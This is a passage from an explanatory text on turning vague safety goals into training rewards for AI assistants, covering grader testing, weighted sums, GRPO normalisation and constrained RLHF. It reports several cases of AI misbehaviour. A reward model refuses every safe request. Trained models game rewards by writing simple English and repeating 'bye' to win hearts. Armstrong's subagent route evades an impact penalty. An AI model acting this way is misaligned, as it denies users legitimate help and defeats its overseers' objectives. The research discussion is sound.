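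Gaps in the instructions also affect the scores. In one experiment by Mu and colleagues, some annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those with the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. The team also trained a reward model on data that included comparisons made from human safety ratings. These ratings were just 1% of the data, but the resulting assistant refused every safe request in the evaluation. This happened because only a third of the data on safe requests included a refusal with a low rating, so there were three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The researchers added low-ranked refusals by hand and trained again, and the human-ratings row in the table above comes from this second version.

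### Penalising side effects

Some researchers have looked for a stand-in that doesn't mention harm at all. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed penalising an agent for changing what it is able to achieve. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can even be random, and the agent receives

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

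Here R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. (The original formula also rescales the penalty.)

A robot might earn 5 for a short route that smashes a vase and 4 for a longer route that doesn't. If smashing the vase lowers the robot's prospects on one auxiliary goal by 6, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5, the short route is worth only 5 − 3 = 2. The robot therefore takes the longer route, even though nobody told it that vases matter.

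The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong described a way for an agent to get around the penalty. The agent builds a second agent to pursue the main goal, then restricts itself so that its own abilities stay about where they would have been if it had done nothing. The penalty is based only on the first agent's abilities, so it doesn't capture most of what the second agent does.

A simpler objection for a chat assistant is that praising a user's plan to resign greatly changes her prospects but barely changes the assistant's, so reply A would incur almost no penalty. The company could instead measure changes in what the user can achieve, but it would need to know which of her goals matter, which brings back most of the original problem.

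### Giving riskiness a degree

Advice can be somewhat risky, and a designer may want a score that reflects this. Lotfi Zadeh's *Fuzzy Sets* (1965) gives a mathematical way to express such degrees. An ordinary set either contains a thing or doesn't, but a fuzzy set contains it to a degree between 0 and 1, which a membership function assigns.

To build one for "gives risky medical advice", the designer needs something to measure. Let x be the number of people who would suffer severe harm if 10,000 people followed the advice. She picks an endpoint a, at or below which advice is clearly not risky, and an endpoint b, at or above which it clearly is. She then draws a straight line between them:

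μ(x) = 0 if x ≤ a
μ(x) = (x − a) / (b − a) if a < x < b
μ(x) = 1 if x ≥ b

If a is 10 and b is 50, advice that would harm 20 people is risky to degree 0.25, and advice that would harm 40 is risky to degree 0.75. These degrees aren't probabilities, because the designer could know exactly how many people the advice would harm and still be unsure whether "risky" is the right word.

The meaning of "risky" doesn't determine the endpoints 10 and 50. If advice that harms 10 people in 10,000 is clearly not risky, then advice that harms 11 presumably isn't either, and there is no obvious place to stop. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, because the border between clear cases and borderline cases is itself vague. The designer could give each endpoint a membership function, but those functions would need endpoints too. She eventually has to choose some endpoints, and her choice can change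 which reply is selected.

| Endpoints a and b | μ(20) | μ(40) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 110 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 and 30 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 30 and 50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the riskier advice is also more helpful by 0.3, and the company picks the reply with the highest helpfulness minus riskiness. With endpoints of 10 and 50, the safer advice wins because the two replies differ more in riskiness than in helpfulness. Raising b from 50 to 110 makes the riskier advice win, although nobody has learned anything new about either reply. A designer should therefore try several defensible endpoints and see whether the winner changes.

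The function is flat below a, so reducing x further doesn't improve the score. If users like riskier advice, training will therefore tend to push x up to a and leave it there. The function is also flat above b, so advice that harms 60 people gets the same score as advice that harms 600.

Nobody knows x for most replies, so in practice a language model has to estimate the degree directly. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) asked Llama 3 70B to score from 0 to 1 how well a reply followed a rule, and the model mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1. Partly because some rules had nothing to do with the reply, the paper switched to a yes-or-no question and used the probability of "Yes" minus the probability of "No" as the score. These scores are finer, but they don't necessarily measure riskiness. A model may give "Yes" and "No" equal probability because the advice is borderline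 or because it has little information about the drug.

### Accepting only what every definition accepts

Supervaluationism is a theory of vagueness that does not use degrees of truth. Kit Fine developed it in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). A sharpening is a reasonable way of making a vague word exact. A statement is true if it is true under every sharpening, false if it is false under every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

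Suppose each reasonable sharpening of "risky" counts advice as risky if it harms at least a set number of people in 10,000, and that this cut-off ranges from 10 to 50 across sharpenings. Advice that harms 5 people is then not risky, advice that harms 60 is risky, and advice that harms 20 is neither, because it is risky under only some sharpenings. A cautious company could accept only advice that isn't risky under any sharpening, which means advice that harms fewer than 10.

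The range of reasonable sharpenings is also vague. If a company makes it too wide, it only loses some good advice, but if it makes it too narrow, it lets through advice that some reasonable people would call risky. The rule can also exclude every response, since a strict definition of harm might exclude any letter that helps the user resign, and a definition that counts omissions might exclude refusing to help.

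Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that "risky" has an exact cut-off that nobody can know, so even a borderline case is either risky or not. This matters less to the company than to philosophers, since a careful designer who believed in a hidden cut-off would also keep well below the range where it might lie.

A practical counterpart of supervaluationism is to use several graders and accept a reply only if all of them call it safe, which guards against missed harm. Wu and colleagues instead use unanimity to guard against false alarms. Because judgements of severe harm are noisy, they count an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise lower it by one level.

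If each of three graders passes 95% of harmless replies and 10% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent, all three will pass 86% of the harmless replies and 0.1% of the harmful ones. Graders with similar training miss some of the same harmful replies, so the real figure would be higher than 0.1%. Unanimity can also be rare. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language models that scored replies on fifteen benchmarks were unanimous on only about 22% of labels, and pairs agreed on 36% to 53%. These were fairly small open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and some benchmarks tested general knowledge, so strong graders with a clear safety policy would probably agree more often.

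Graders may also disagree because they are careless rather than because "risky" is vague. It would be closer to supervaluationism to give one strong grader several defensible written definitions of "risky" and accept only replies that pass under all of them.

### Testing a score before training on it

The simplest test is to compare the score with human judgements, but the percentage of agreement can mislead. Cohen's kappa corrects it for agreement by chance:

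κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the usual labels for kappa, including "fair" for 0.21 to 0.40 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. If a grader and an expert each call 90% of replies harmful, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so 86% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.22. If each calls half the replies harmful, the same 86% gives 0.72. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a model that graded counselling dialogues agreed with experts on 77.9% to 86.8% of cases, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. All the dialogues came from harmful categories, which makes chance agreement likely.

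Overall agreement can also hide failures on borderline cases. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 conversations in which a user describes a serious illness, says they will treat it without a doctor, and keeps asking about medication. They ran these with eight language models, and GPT-4o graded the 12,000 replies as safe, leaky or unsafe. A leaky reply reveals relevant information about medication but doesn't recommend or confirm a treatment. Two physicians independently labelled 1,200 of these replies, then resolved their disagreements.

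GPT-4o matched the physicians' final labels on 94.3% of replies, with a kappa of 0.895. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.977 for safe replies and 0.946 for unsafe ones, but 0.583 for the middle class, leaky replies. Only 48 of the 1,200 replies were leaky, so mistakes on them barely affected overall agreement. The physicians also found them hard to label, and 69 of their 94 initial disagreements involved a leaky label. The headline result, the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, is 71.6% if leaky replies count as acceptable and 78.7% if they count as unsafe.

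Newer graders get similar results. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched a manual review on 269 of 300 safety decisions, though the reviewers inspected disagreements case by case, which may produce more agreement than blind rating would. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.74 between language models and people on whether a final response was unsafe, in a sample of 80. Wu and colleagues' grader reached 0.80, slightly above the 0.78 between physicians, but its task was easier because the physicians had already decided which actions were harmful and the grader only had to find those actions in a reply. This is a good reason to have people make the vague judgements in advance when the possible actions can be listed.

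Calibration is a separate test. If a grader reports 80% confidence that each of a hundred replies is unsafe, about eighty of them should be unsafe. Jamil and Schmitt found that their grader's stated confidence was not calibrated, so they didn't use it to filter replies. A grader's scores can also be consistently too high or too low. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model grader with three experts on two 100-point scales, one for how well models resist misuse and one for how harmful their output is. The grader ranked cases in roughly the same order as the experts, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but scored 23.8 points higher on resistance and 18.4 points higher on harm. A constant shift doesn't affect training, but it does affect which models pass a threshold. If the minimum resistance score is 50, a model that just passes with the grader might get only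 about 26 from the experts.

A company can sometimes correct such a shift. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a stable ratio between human and model scores on most measures, which allows a simple correction. However, the model's scores differed most from human scores on the safety measures.

An absolute borderline case has no correct label to test against, so it makes more sense to compare the grader with the spread of human answers. The grader in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) receives reference examples with all five human ratings and the reasons for them, where most methods would provide one consensus label. Agreement among language models is a poor substitute for comparison with human answers because, as Jin and colleagues point out, it doesn't establish agreement with experts.

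All these tests use replies that models already give. Training will push the model towards replies that the grader overrates, so the company should also draw a large sample, pick the replies with the highest safety scores, and have people read them.

### Leaving the goal unscored

If no score passes these tests, the company can leave harm out of the objective and let a person veto individual high-stakes replies or a whole model before launch. There is then no safety score to game during training, and the reviewer can judge borderline cases without scoring them. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* lends some support to keeping people involved, as it recommends language models for a first pass and human review for safety-sensitive work. But Wu and colleagues argue that people can't keep up with reviewing every output, so a veto on individual replies has to be selective.

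A veto also doesn't make the assistant careful. If training on approval has removed the care that the reference policy had, the reviewer can only reject one bad model after another. Repeated attempts weaken the veto. If a reviewer misses a serious flaw 5% of the time and the company submits twenty flawed models, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming the reviewer's mistakes are independent. The company would then be optimising against its reviewer, even though it never gave harm a score.

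## Adding the scores together with weights

Once each goal has a score, the simplest way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by a weight and add up the results. For the resignation letter, let w be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on safety. The total is

U = w·h + (1 − w)·s

A weighted sum is the default way to combine scores. Mu and colleagues use one for their rule-based rewards, and Liu, Dong and colleagues note in *GDPO* (2026) that researchers who train a model on several rewards generally add them.

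| Reply | h | s | Equal weights | 0.7 on h, 0.3 on s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.755 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.600 | 0.440 |

With equal weights, B has the highest total. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, A wins by a small margin. B wins whenever w is between 0.29 and 0.67, while A wins above that range and C wins below it.

The weights fix an exchange rate between the scores. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, a unit of safety is worth 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 units of helpfulness. Moving from A to B gains 0.50 of safety, which is worth 0.21 of helpfulness, but loses 0.25 of helpfulness, so A still has the higher total. The rate is also the same everywhere on the scale. Raising s from 0.10 to 0.20 adds as much to the total as raising it from 0.80 to 0.90, although the first change might save somebody from ruin and the second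 might only improve a caveat. A weighted sum therefore always lets a high score on one goal make up for a low score on another.

### Replies that no weights choose

If the assistant can't write reply B, its middle option is reply E, at (0.40, 0.80), which gives the user a bare outline of a letter and urges her to see a financial adviser first. E is Pareto-optimal, because A is less safe and C is less helpful. But E scores higher than A only if w is below 0.476, and higher than C only if w is above 0.5, so no weight makes E the top choice.

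A graph with h on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical one shows why. All points with the same total lie on a straight line, and changing the weights changes its slope. The winner is the last reply this line touches as it slides outwards. A line from A to C has a height of 0.813 at h = 0.40, so E, at 0.80, is just below it, and the sliding line always passes E before it reaches whichever of A and C is further out. B is far above the line from A to C, which is why it wins under many weightings. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, state the general result that no linear weighting favours a solution in a concave region of the Pareto front, where the set of best trade-offs bends inwards.

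A designer who tunes the weights will see the assistant's behaviour change suddenly. With A, C and E available, the assistant refuses to help until w reaches 0.483, then switches straight to the glowing letter.

A policy that gives C 73% of the time and A 27% of the time averages (0.40, 0.813), which is slightly better than E, but each user gets only one reply. About a quarter of users would get the reply that flatters them into resigning, and the rest would get no help. If harm happens to individual users, the refusals don't make up for the flattery. A KL penalty reduces the problem because the trained policy keeps some probability on every reply, but E still can't become the most likely reply unless the reference policy already favoured it.

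### Why weights mean nothing without scales

If the company reports safety on a scale from 0 to 10 and keeps equal weights, the totals become 1.98 for A, 4.35 for B and 5.10 for C. The refusal now wins, although nobody's judgement of the responses has changed. This mistake is easy to make with reward models because each has its own scale, and a gap of 1 in a helpfulness model's scores doesn't indicate how much safety the raters would give up for it.

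Even two scores that both run from 0 to 1 can have very different effects on training. A common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws a group of replies to the same message, adds up each reply's rewards and computes an advantage:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes replies with positive advantages more likely and replies with negative ones less likely, so a score's influence depends on how much it varies within the group. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for uncorrelated rewards and a very large group, the correlation between a reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.10, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so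 the first reward has very little effect on training.

The safety score is likely to have the least effect on training, because most replies to an ordinary message are about equally safe. If s has a standard deviation of 0.05 within a group and h has one of 0.30, then with equal weights the correlation between s and the advantage is only 0.16.

As a remedy, Ichihara and colleagues normalise each reward separately, subtracting its group mean and dividing by its group standard deviation, before adding the rewards together. They tested this on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability of a small Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. Some of its outputs were in simple English, which the readability formula scored at 0.99. A language model judge preferred the trained model to the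 original in only 35.6% of comparisons. With separate normalisation, both rewards rose slightly and the judge preferred the trained model in 68.8% of comparisons. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for the new method and 14.7% before training.

But most of the difference disappeared when the researchers improved the score by adding a large penalty for outputs in the wrong language, which cut the GRPO figure to 1.2%. Fixing the scales once, using statistics from an earlier dataset, also prevented the problem on the Japanese task. A designer should therefore check the scales before training, and normalising within each group is only one way to adjust them.

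Liu and colleagues also normalise each reward separately, because adding rewards first can erase differences between replies. They then rescale the sum across the whole training batch. Suppose a group has two replies, each can pass or fail two tests, and one reply fails both. If the other passes one test, GRPO gives the two replies advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. If it passes both, GRPO still gives the same advantages, whereas separate normalisation gives −1.41 and 1.41.

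| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Competition maths (AIME), DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |

On the maths problems, GDPO avoided most of the damage that GRPO did to accuracy. Other groups have since adopted GDPO, for example in *APE* (2026), which trains a model to improve prompts for image generators, and in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). Liu and colleagues tested the method with rewards that a program can check, such as a correct answer or a length, so their results provide little evidence about how it would work with a vague goal.

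Normalising is particularly risky for a vague goal. Three replies with safety scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00 get the same normalised scores as three replies at 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90. The differences in the first group may be only grader noise, yet training will give them as much weight as the real differences in the second. Giving every score equal influence is also a value judgement. Ichihara and colleagues concede that it can be a poor choice when one goal matters more, using safety and style as their example.

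### When changing a weight changes nothing

Liu and colleagues also tried using weights to express priorities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give correct maths answers within a length limit, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong answers. With GRPO on the AIME problems, the shifts were 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect.

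Their explanation is that brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length reward was close to its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. Halving the weight on an easy goal does not make it harder to learn. A company could have the same problem if its safety score rewards warnings, since a model can learn to add warnings long before it learns to work out how long someone's savings will last.

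They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length then had a steady and predictable effect. The rule is no longer a plain weighted sum, because the value of a short answer now depends on the correctness score.

### Choosing the weights

Shi and Knox set weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of invented outcomes. If she prefers outcome X to outcome Y, the right weights must give X at least as high a total as Y, which rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary. Their algorithm constructs each pair so that the boundary cuts the region of remaining weights roughly in half. This takes on the order of n log(nR/ε) questions, where n is the number of scores, R is the size of the starting region and ε is the error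 the designer will accept.

With two scores, only the weight w is unknown. The company might ask a rater whether she would rather have 0.1 more helpfulness or 0.1 more safety. If she picks safety, w is below 0.5. The company could then offer her 0.3 more helpfulness or 0.1 more safety, which are equally good at w = 0.25. If she picks helpfulness, w is between 0.25 and 0.5. Seven such questions narrow w to a range less than 0.01 wide. For this message she can stop much earlier, because B wins for any w between 0.29 and 0.67. These choices are hard to present because nobody has a feeling for 0.1 units of safety, so the company would have to show her actual replies or outcomes that differ by about that much.

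Every question splits the weights that are still possible, so no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Shi and Knox present this as an advantage, because the method needs no procedure for resolving conflicts, but it also hides mistakes. Suppose the rater's true weight is 0.45 and she answers the first question wrongly. The method discards everything below 0.5, and her later answers can only move the estimate down towards 0.5. If she gets one question in ten wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in seven questions is 52%.

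The company can look for mistakes by repeating early questions in a different form. The answers may then conflict. If one implies that w is below 0.4 and another that it is above 0.6, no weight fits both, and what the company should do depends on the cause:

- If the rater misread a question, the company can ask it again.
- If two raters hold different values, a statistical fit will produce a compromise, perhaps 0.5, that neither of them believes in. Somebody has to decide whether to use it.
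- If the case is borderline, the rater should be free to answer "I can't say". The company then keeps the whole range of weights and checks whether they all choose the same reply.

A fourth possibility is that the rater is consistent and the weighted sum is wrong. If someone prefers E to both A and C, w would have to be both below 0.476 and above 0.5, which is impossible. Shi and Knox defend linear rewards partly by arguing that a designer can put any curvature into the features. That works here. If the company replaces h and s with their square roots, equal weights rank E first, with 1.527 against 1.522 for A and 1.447 for C. But the designer has to know that she needs the square roots, and she won't learn this from a method whose output never shows a conflict.

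Choosing weights based on the scores' ranges takes less work. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains search agents on the quality of their answers plus a bonus for finding useful documents. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. Before training on the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to saved attempts, including a main sample of 3,840, and counted how often the bonus reversed the ranking of two attempts. A company could do the same with saved replies and have people read the pairs whose ranking is reversed.

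### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta varied a single weight and tested the results on real users. Users of its chatbot can react to a message with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose this signal partly because it predicted whether new users came back. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's share of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week.

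They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict Love reactions, and combined it with existing reward models for helpfulness and safety. Starting from a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, they repeatedly drew four replies, kept the best one and trained the model towards it, with a KL penalty. The three versions differed only in the weight given to the Love reward model.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
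|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version received at least a million prompts from users. The gains are real but imprecisely measured, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. In absolute terms, the aggressive version raised the rate from 0.100% of messages to 0.128%.

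Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because only the gaps between rewards are meaningful. A gap of 0.07 means that raters would prefer the baseline's reply about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means about 56%. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both versions but didn't grow with the weight on Love. The researchers found that Love and safety conflicted, partly because users seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so they relied on the safety reward to correct the bias.

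The replies became more cheerful, a change in the same direction as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. The model also learned to raise its Love score by saying goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version began to overuse endings such as "bye, sending love!", and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on Love asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The researchers found that trying several weights effectively limited this behaviour, and they judged the moderate version a healthy balance. They suggest it would be better to reward Love only when the helpfulness score is high, which resembles the conditional reward that Liu and colleagues used.

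Meta, however, gave each reward model its own prompts instead of adding three scores for the same reply. It scored helpfulness on instructions and reasoning problems, safety on adversarial prompts, and Love on messages from ordinary users. The weights therefore controlled how strongly each set of prompts influenced the shared model. In such a design, a message from someone about to resign would probably be among the ordinary ones, so the Love model would score the reply and the safety model would not. The safety reward could protect her only if the caution learned from adversarial prompts carried over to her message. A company with a vague goal like "do not harm the person you advise" needs the safety score on these ordinary messages.

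### Whether one number can express the goal

A weighted sum turns several scores into a single number, or scalar. Researchers disagree about whether any scalar is enough. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued that maximising a scalar reward could produce every ability we associate with intelligence. They accepted that agents have several objectives, but said a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them.

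Vamplew and colleagues replied that some good trade-offs, such as reply E, can't be reached with any choice of weights. They added that no scalar can represent a lexicographic order, which compares replies on safety first and uses helpfulness only to break ties. They also argued that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt at once when priorities change, while one trained only on the total must learn again. In their view, relying on a scalar reward also creates unacceptable risks of unsafe behaviour.

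Reply E is a problem for weighted sums but not for scalars in general. A designer who scores each reply by the lower of h and s still has one number, and it ranks E (0.40) above A (0.30) and C (0.20). The point about lexicographic order is correct when scores vary continuously, but it matters less with a short list of options. For A, B and C, any weight on safety above 0.72 gives the same ranking as putting safety first. The argument about changing priorities holds for any formula, so the company has a practical reason to store h and s separately even if it trains on their sum, because nobody can tell from a total of 0.755 alone that the reply had a safety score of 0.30.

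Formal results also show what scalar rewards can't express, usually for Markov rewards, which depend only on the situation, action and result of the latest step. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective and find that several can each express a task that the others can't. They argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

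The three replies show one such limit. Suppose the company wants to rank policies by the lower of their average helpfulness and average safety. A policy that always gives A scores 0.30, and one that always gives C scores 0.20. A policy that gives each half the time averages 0.575 for helpfulness and 0.65 for safety, so it scores 0.575 and ranks above both. No Markov reward can produce this ranking, because the expected reward of a half-and-half mixture is always midway between those of the two policies.

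For an assistant, the limit to the latest step matters less than it seems, because the situation can include the whole conversation so far. A grader can score "Don't mislead this user" one reply at a time, for example. The limit still matters for goals about averages across many conversations, such as "Mislead no more than one user in a thousand". Designers often handle these goals with Lagrange multipliers, which are weights that training adjusts as it goes.

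All 17 formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare also rank any two policies as better, worse or exactly equal, which fits vague goals badly. A borderline pair of assistants has no correct ranking. The two needn't be equally safe either, because a small improvement to one might still not make it clearly safer than the other. The designer has to decide how to rank such pairs before she can use any of these formalisms.

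## Making safety a constraint or a first priority

In a weighted sum, enough extra helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. A company that doesn't want this can set a minimum level of safety and look for the most helpful assistant that reaches it. It can also compare replies first on safety and then on helpfulness. Either way, it has to decide how much safety is enough instead of how much helpfulness a unit of safety is worth.

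### A minimum for average safety

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It lists the situations the agent can face, the actions it can take, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the reward for each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs and a limit on the expected total of each. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that stay within every limit. For an assistant that writes one reply to each message, the problem is to

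maximise mean h, subject to mean s ≥ t

where t is a threshold that the designer chooses. (Designers also use constraints to stop training from over-optimising a reward model, which is a separate purpose.)

Suppose the company sets t at 0.75. A policy that always gives B has a mean safety of 0.80, which is 0.05 above the minimum. The most helpful policy that still meets the minimum gives B 90% of the time and A 10% of the time. This lowers mean safety to exactly 0.75 and raises mean helpfulness from 0.70 to 0.725.

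A constraint on the average therefore permits a certain share of unsafe replies. One user in ten gets the glowing letter with tomorrow's date, and the assistant still meets its safety target. Making B safer increases this share. If engineers raise B's safety score from 0.80 to 0.90, the best policy gives A 25% of the time, because B then exceeds the required average by a wider margin.

### How training finds the multiplier

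The usual way to solve the problem is the Lagrangian method, which moves the constraint into the objective:

L = mean h + λ × (mean s − t)

The number λ is called a Lagrange multiplier and can't be negative. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep λ fixed and change the policy to increase L.
2. Measure mean safety and set λ to max(0, λ + η × (t − mean s)), where η is a step size.

λ rises when the policy breaks the constraint, which gives safety more weight in the next round, and falls when the policy meets the constraint with a margin.

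In the example, the solution is λ = 0.5. The value of h + λs is then 1.10 for both A and B and 0.70 for C. Because A and B tie, a mixture of them can be optimal. The multiplier λ is also the rate at which the best mean helpfulness falls as the threshold rises, so raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers that mean by 0.005.

A constraint on average safety works like a weighted sum, except that training finds the weight. This solves the problem of scales because the weight adjusts to the scale and the policy stays the same. For example, if a company reports safety from 0 to 10 and sets the threshold at 7.5, training finds a weight of 0.05.

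Finding the multiplier can be difficult. Suppose λ is 0.47, η is 1, and each round finds the best policy for the current λ. Since λ is below 0.5, the policy always gives A, mean safety is 0.30, and λ rises to 0.92. The policy then always gives B, and λ falls by 0.05 a round. After nine rounds of B, λ is back at 0.47 and the policy returns to A. Averaged over these ten rounds, the mix is 90% B and 10% A, but no single round's policy produces that mix, and the company releases only the policy from the last round.

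A KL penalty makes the policy change gradually with λ. If the reference policy gives each reply a third of the time and β is 0.1, a λ of about 0.90 meets the constraint exactly, and the policy gives A about 11% of the time, B 85% and C the rest. But Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, point out that even then the standard method generally guarantees only that the average over all rounds converges. They illustrate this with a simple game in which one player chooses x to increase xy and the other chooses y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral away from the solution, and after 100 steps they are 64% further from it than when they started.

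Their remedy is an optimistic method. Each round begins with a trial update of the policy and the multiplier, based on the previous round's trial values. The method then returns to where the round began and makes the real update using the new trial values, which damps the circling. Li and colleagues prove that the last policy converges to the best one under three assumptions:

- Some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare, which is known as Slater's condition.
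- The scores are bounded.
- The reference policy gives every possible reply some probability.

A neural network can't represent every policy exactly, so for a real language model the proof shows only that training ends near the best policy. How near depends on estimation error and on how well the network can represent policies. The optimistic method still solves the same problem as before, so in the example even a perfect run produces a policy that chooses A 10% of the time.

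### Stricter constraints

The company can reduce the share of A by constraining something other than the average.

| Constraint | Largest share of A | Mean h |
|---|---|---|
| Mean safety is at least 0.75 | 10% | 0.725 |
| The same, with 90% confidence from 1,000 test replies | 8.8% | 0.722 |
| Mean safety of the worst 20% of replies is at least 0.75 | 2% | 0.705 |
| Every reply scores at least 0.75 | 0% | 0.700 |

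The high-confidence version allows for sampling error, since a company estimates mean safety from a sample that might be unusually safe by chance. For 90% confidence, the sample mean has to exceed 0.75 by about 1.3 standard errors. A sample of 1,000 replies passes if at most 88 of them are A, and a sample of 100 passes if at most 6 are. More testing therefore brings the permitted share of A replies closer to 10%, because this constraint guards against misjudging the average and still allows safe replies to offset unsafe ones.

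The third row uses conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a cost Z, *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) defines it as the mean of the worst fraction ε of outcomes:

CVaR_ε(Z) = average of Z over the worst ε of cases

When ε is 1, this is the ordinary mean. In the example, the permitted share of A is 10% of ε, so the designer can make it as small as she likes by lowering ε. She could instead require that at most 2% of replies score below 0.75, but that rule would treat a score of 0.74 and a score of zero alike. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) prefers CVaR because a limit on a single quantile ignores how bad the more extreme outcomes are.

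A constraint on every reply removes A and lowers mean helpfulness by only 0.025 here. The reduction would be far larger if many messages had no helpful reply above the threshold.

### Safe RLHF

The best-known use of a constraint in training a language model is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), which builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The researchers asked annotators to rank replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Annotators agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

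The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model and the safety data trained a cost model, in which a higher number means more harm. Comparisons alone would leave the cost model without a meaningful zero. Dai and colleagues therefore also fitted the cost C to the safety labels, with

P(annotators label the reply harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of zero marks the border between safe and unsafe, and at a cost of −3 the model predicts a harmful label about 5% of the time.

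They wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for all possible replies, so they constrained the mean cost instead. They updated the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (mean cost − limit)

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds with limits of 0, −3 and −3. Before the second and third rounds, they tried to provoke harmful replies and added the successful prompts to the training data. According to human annotators, the share of harmful replies on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. People also rated the final model as more helpful than the original.

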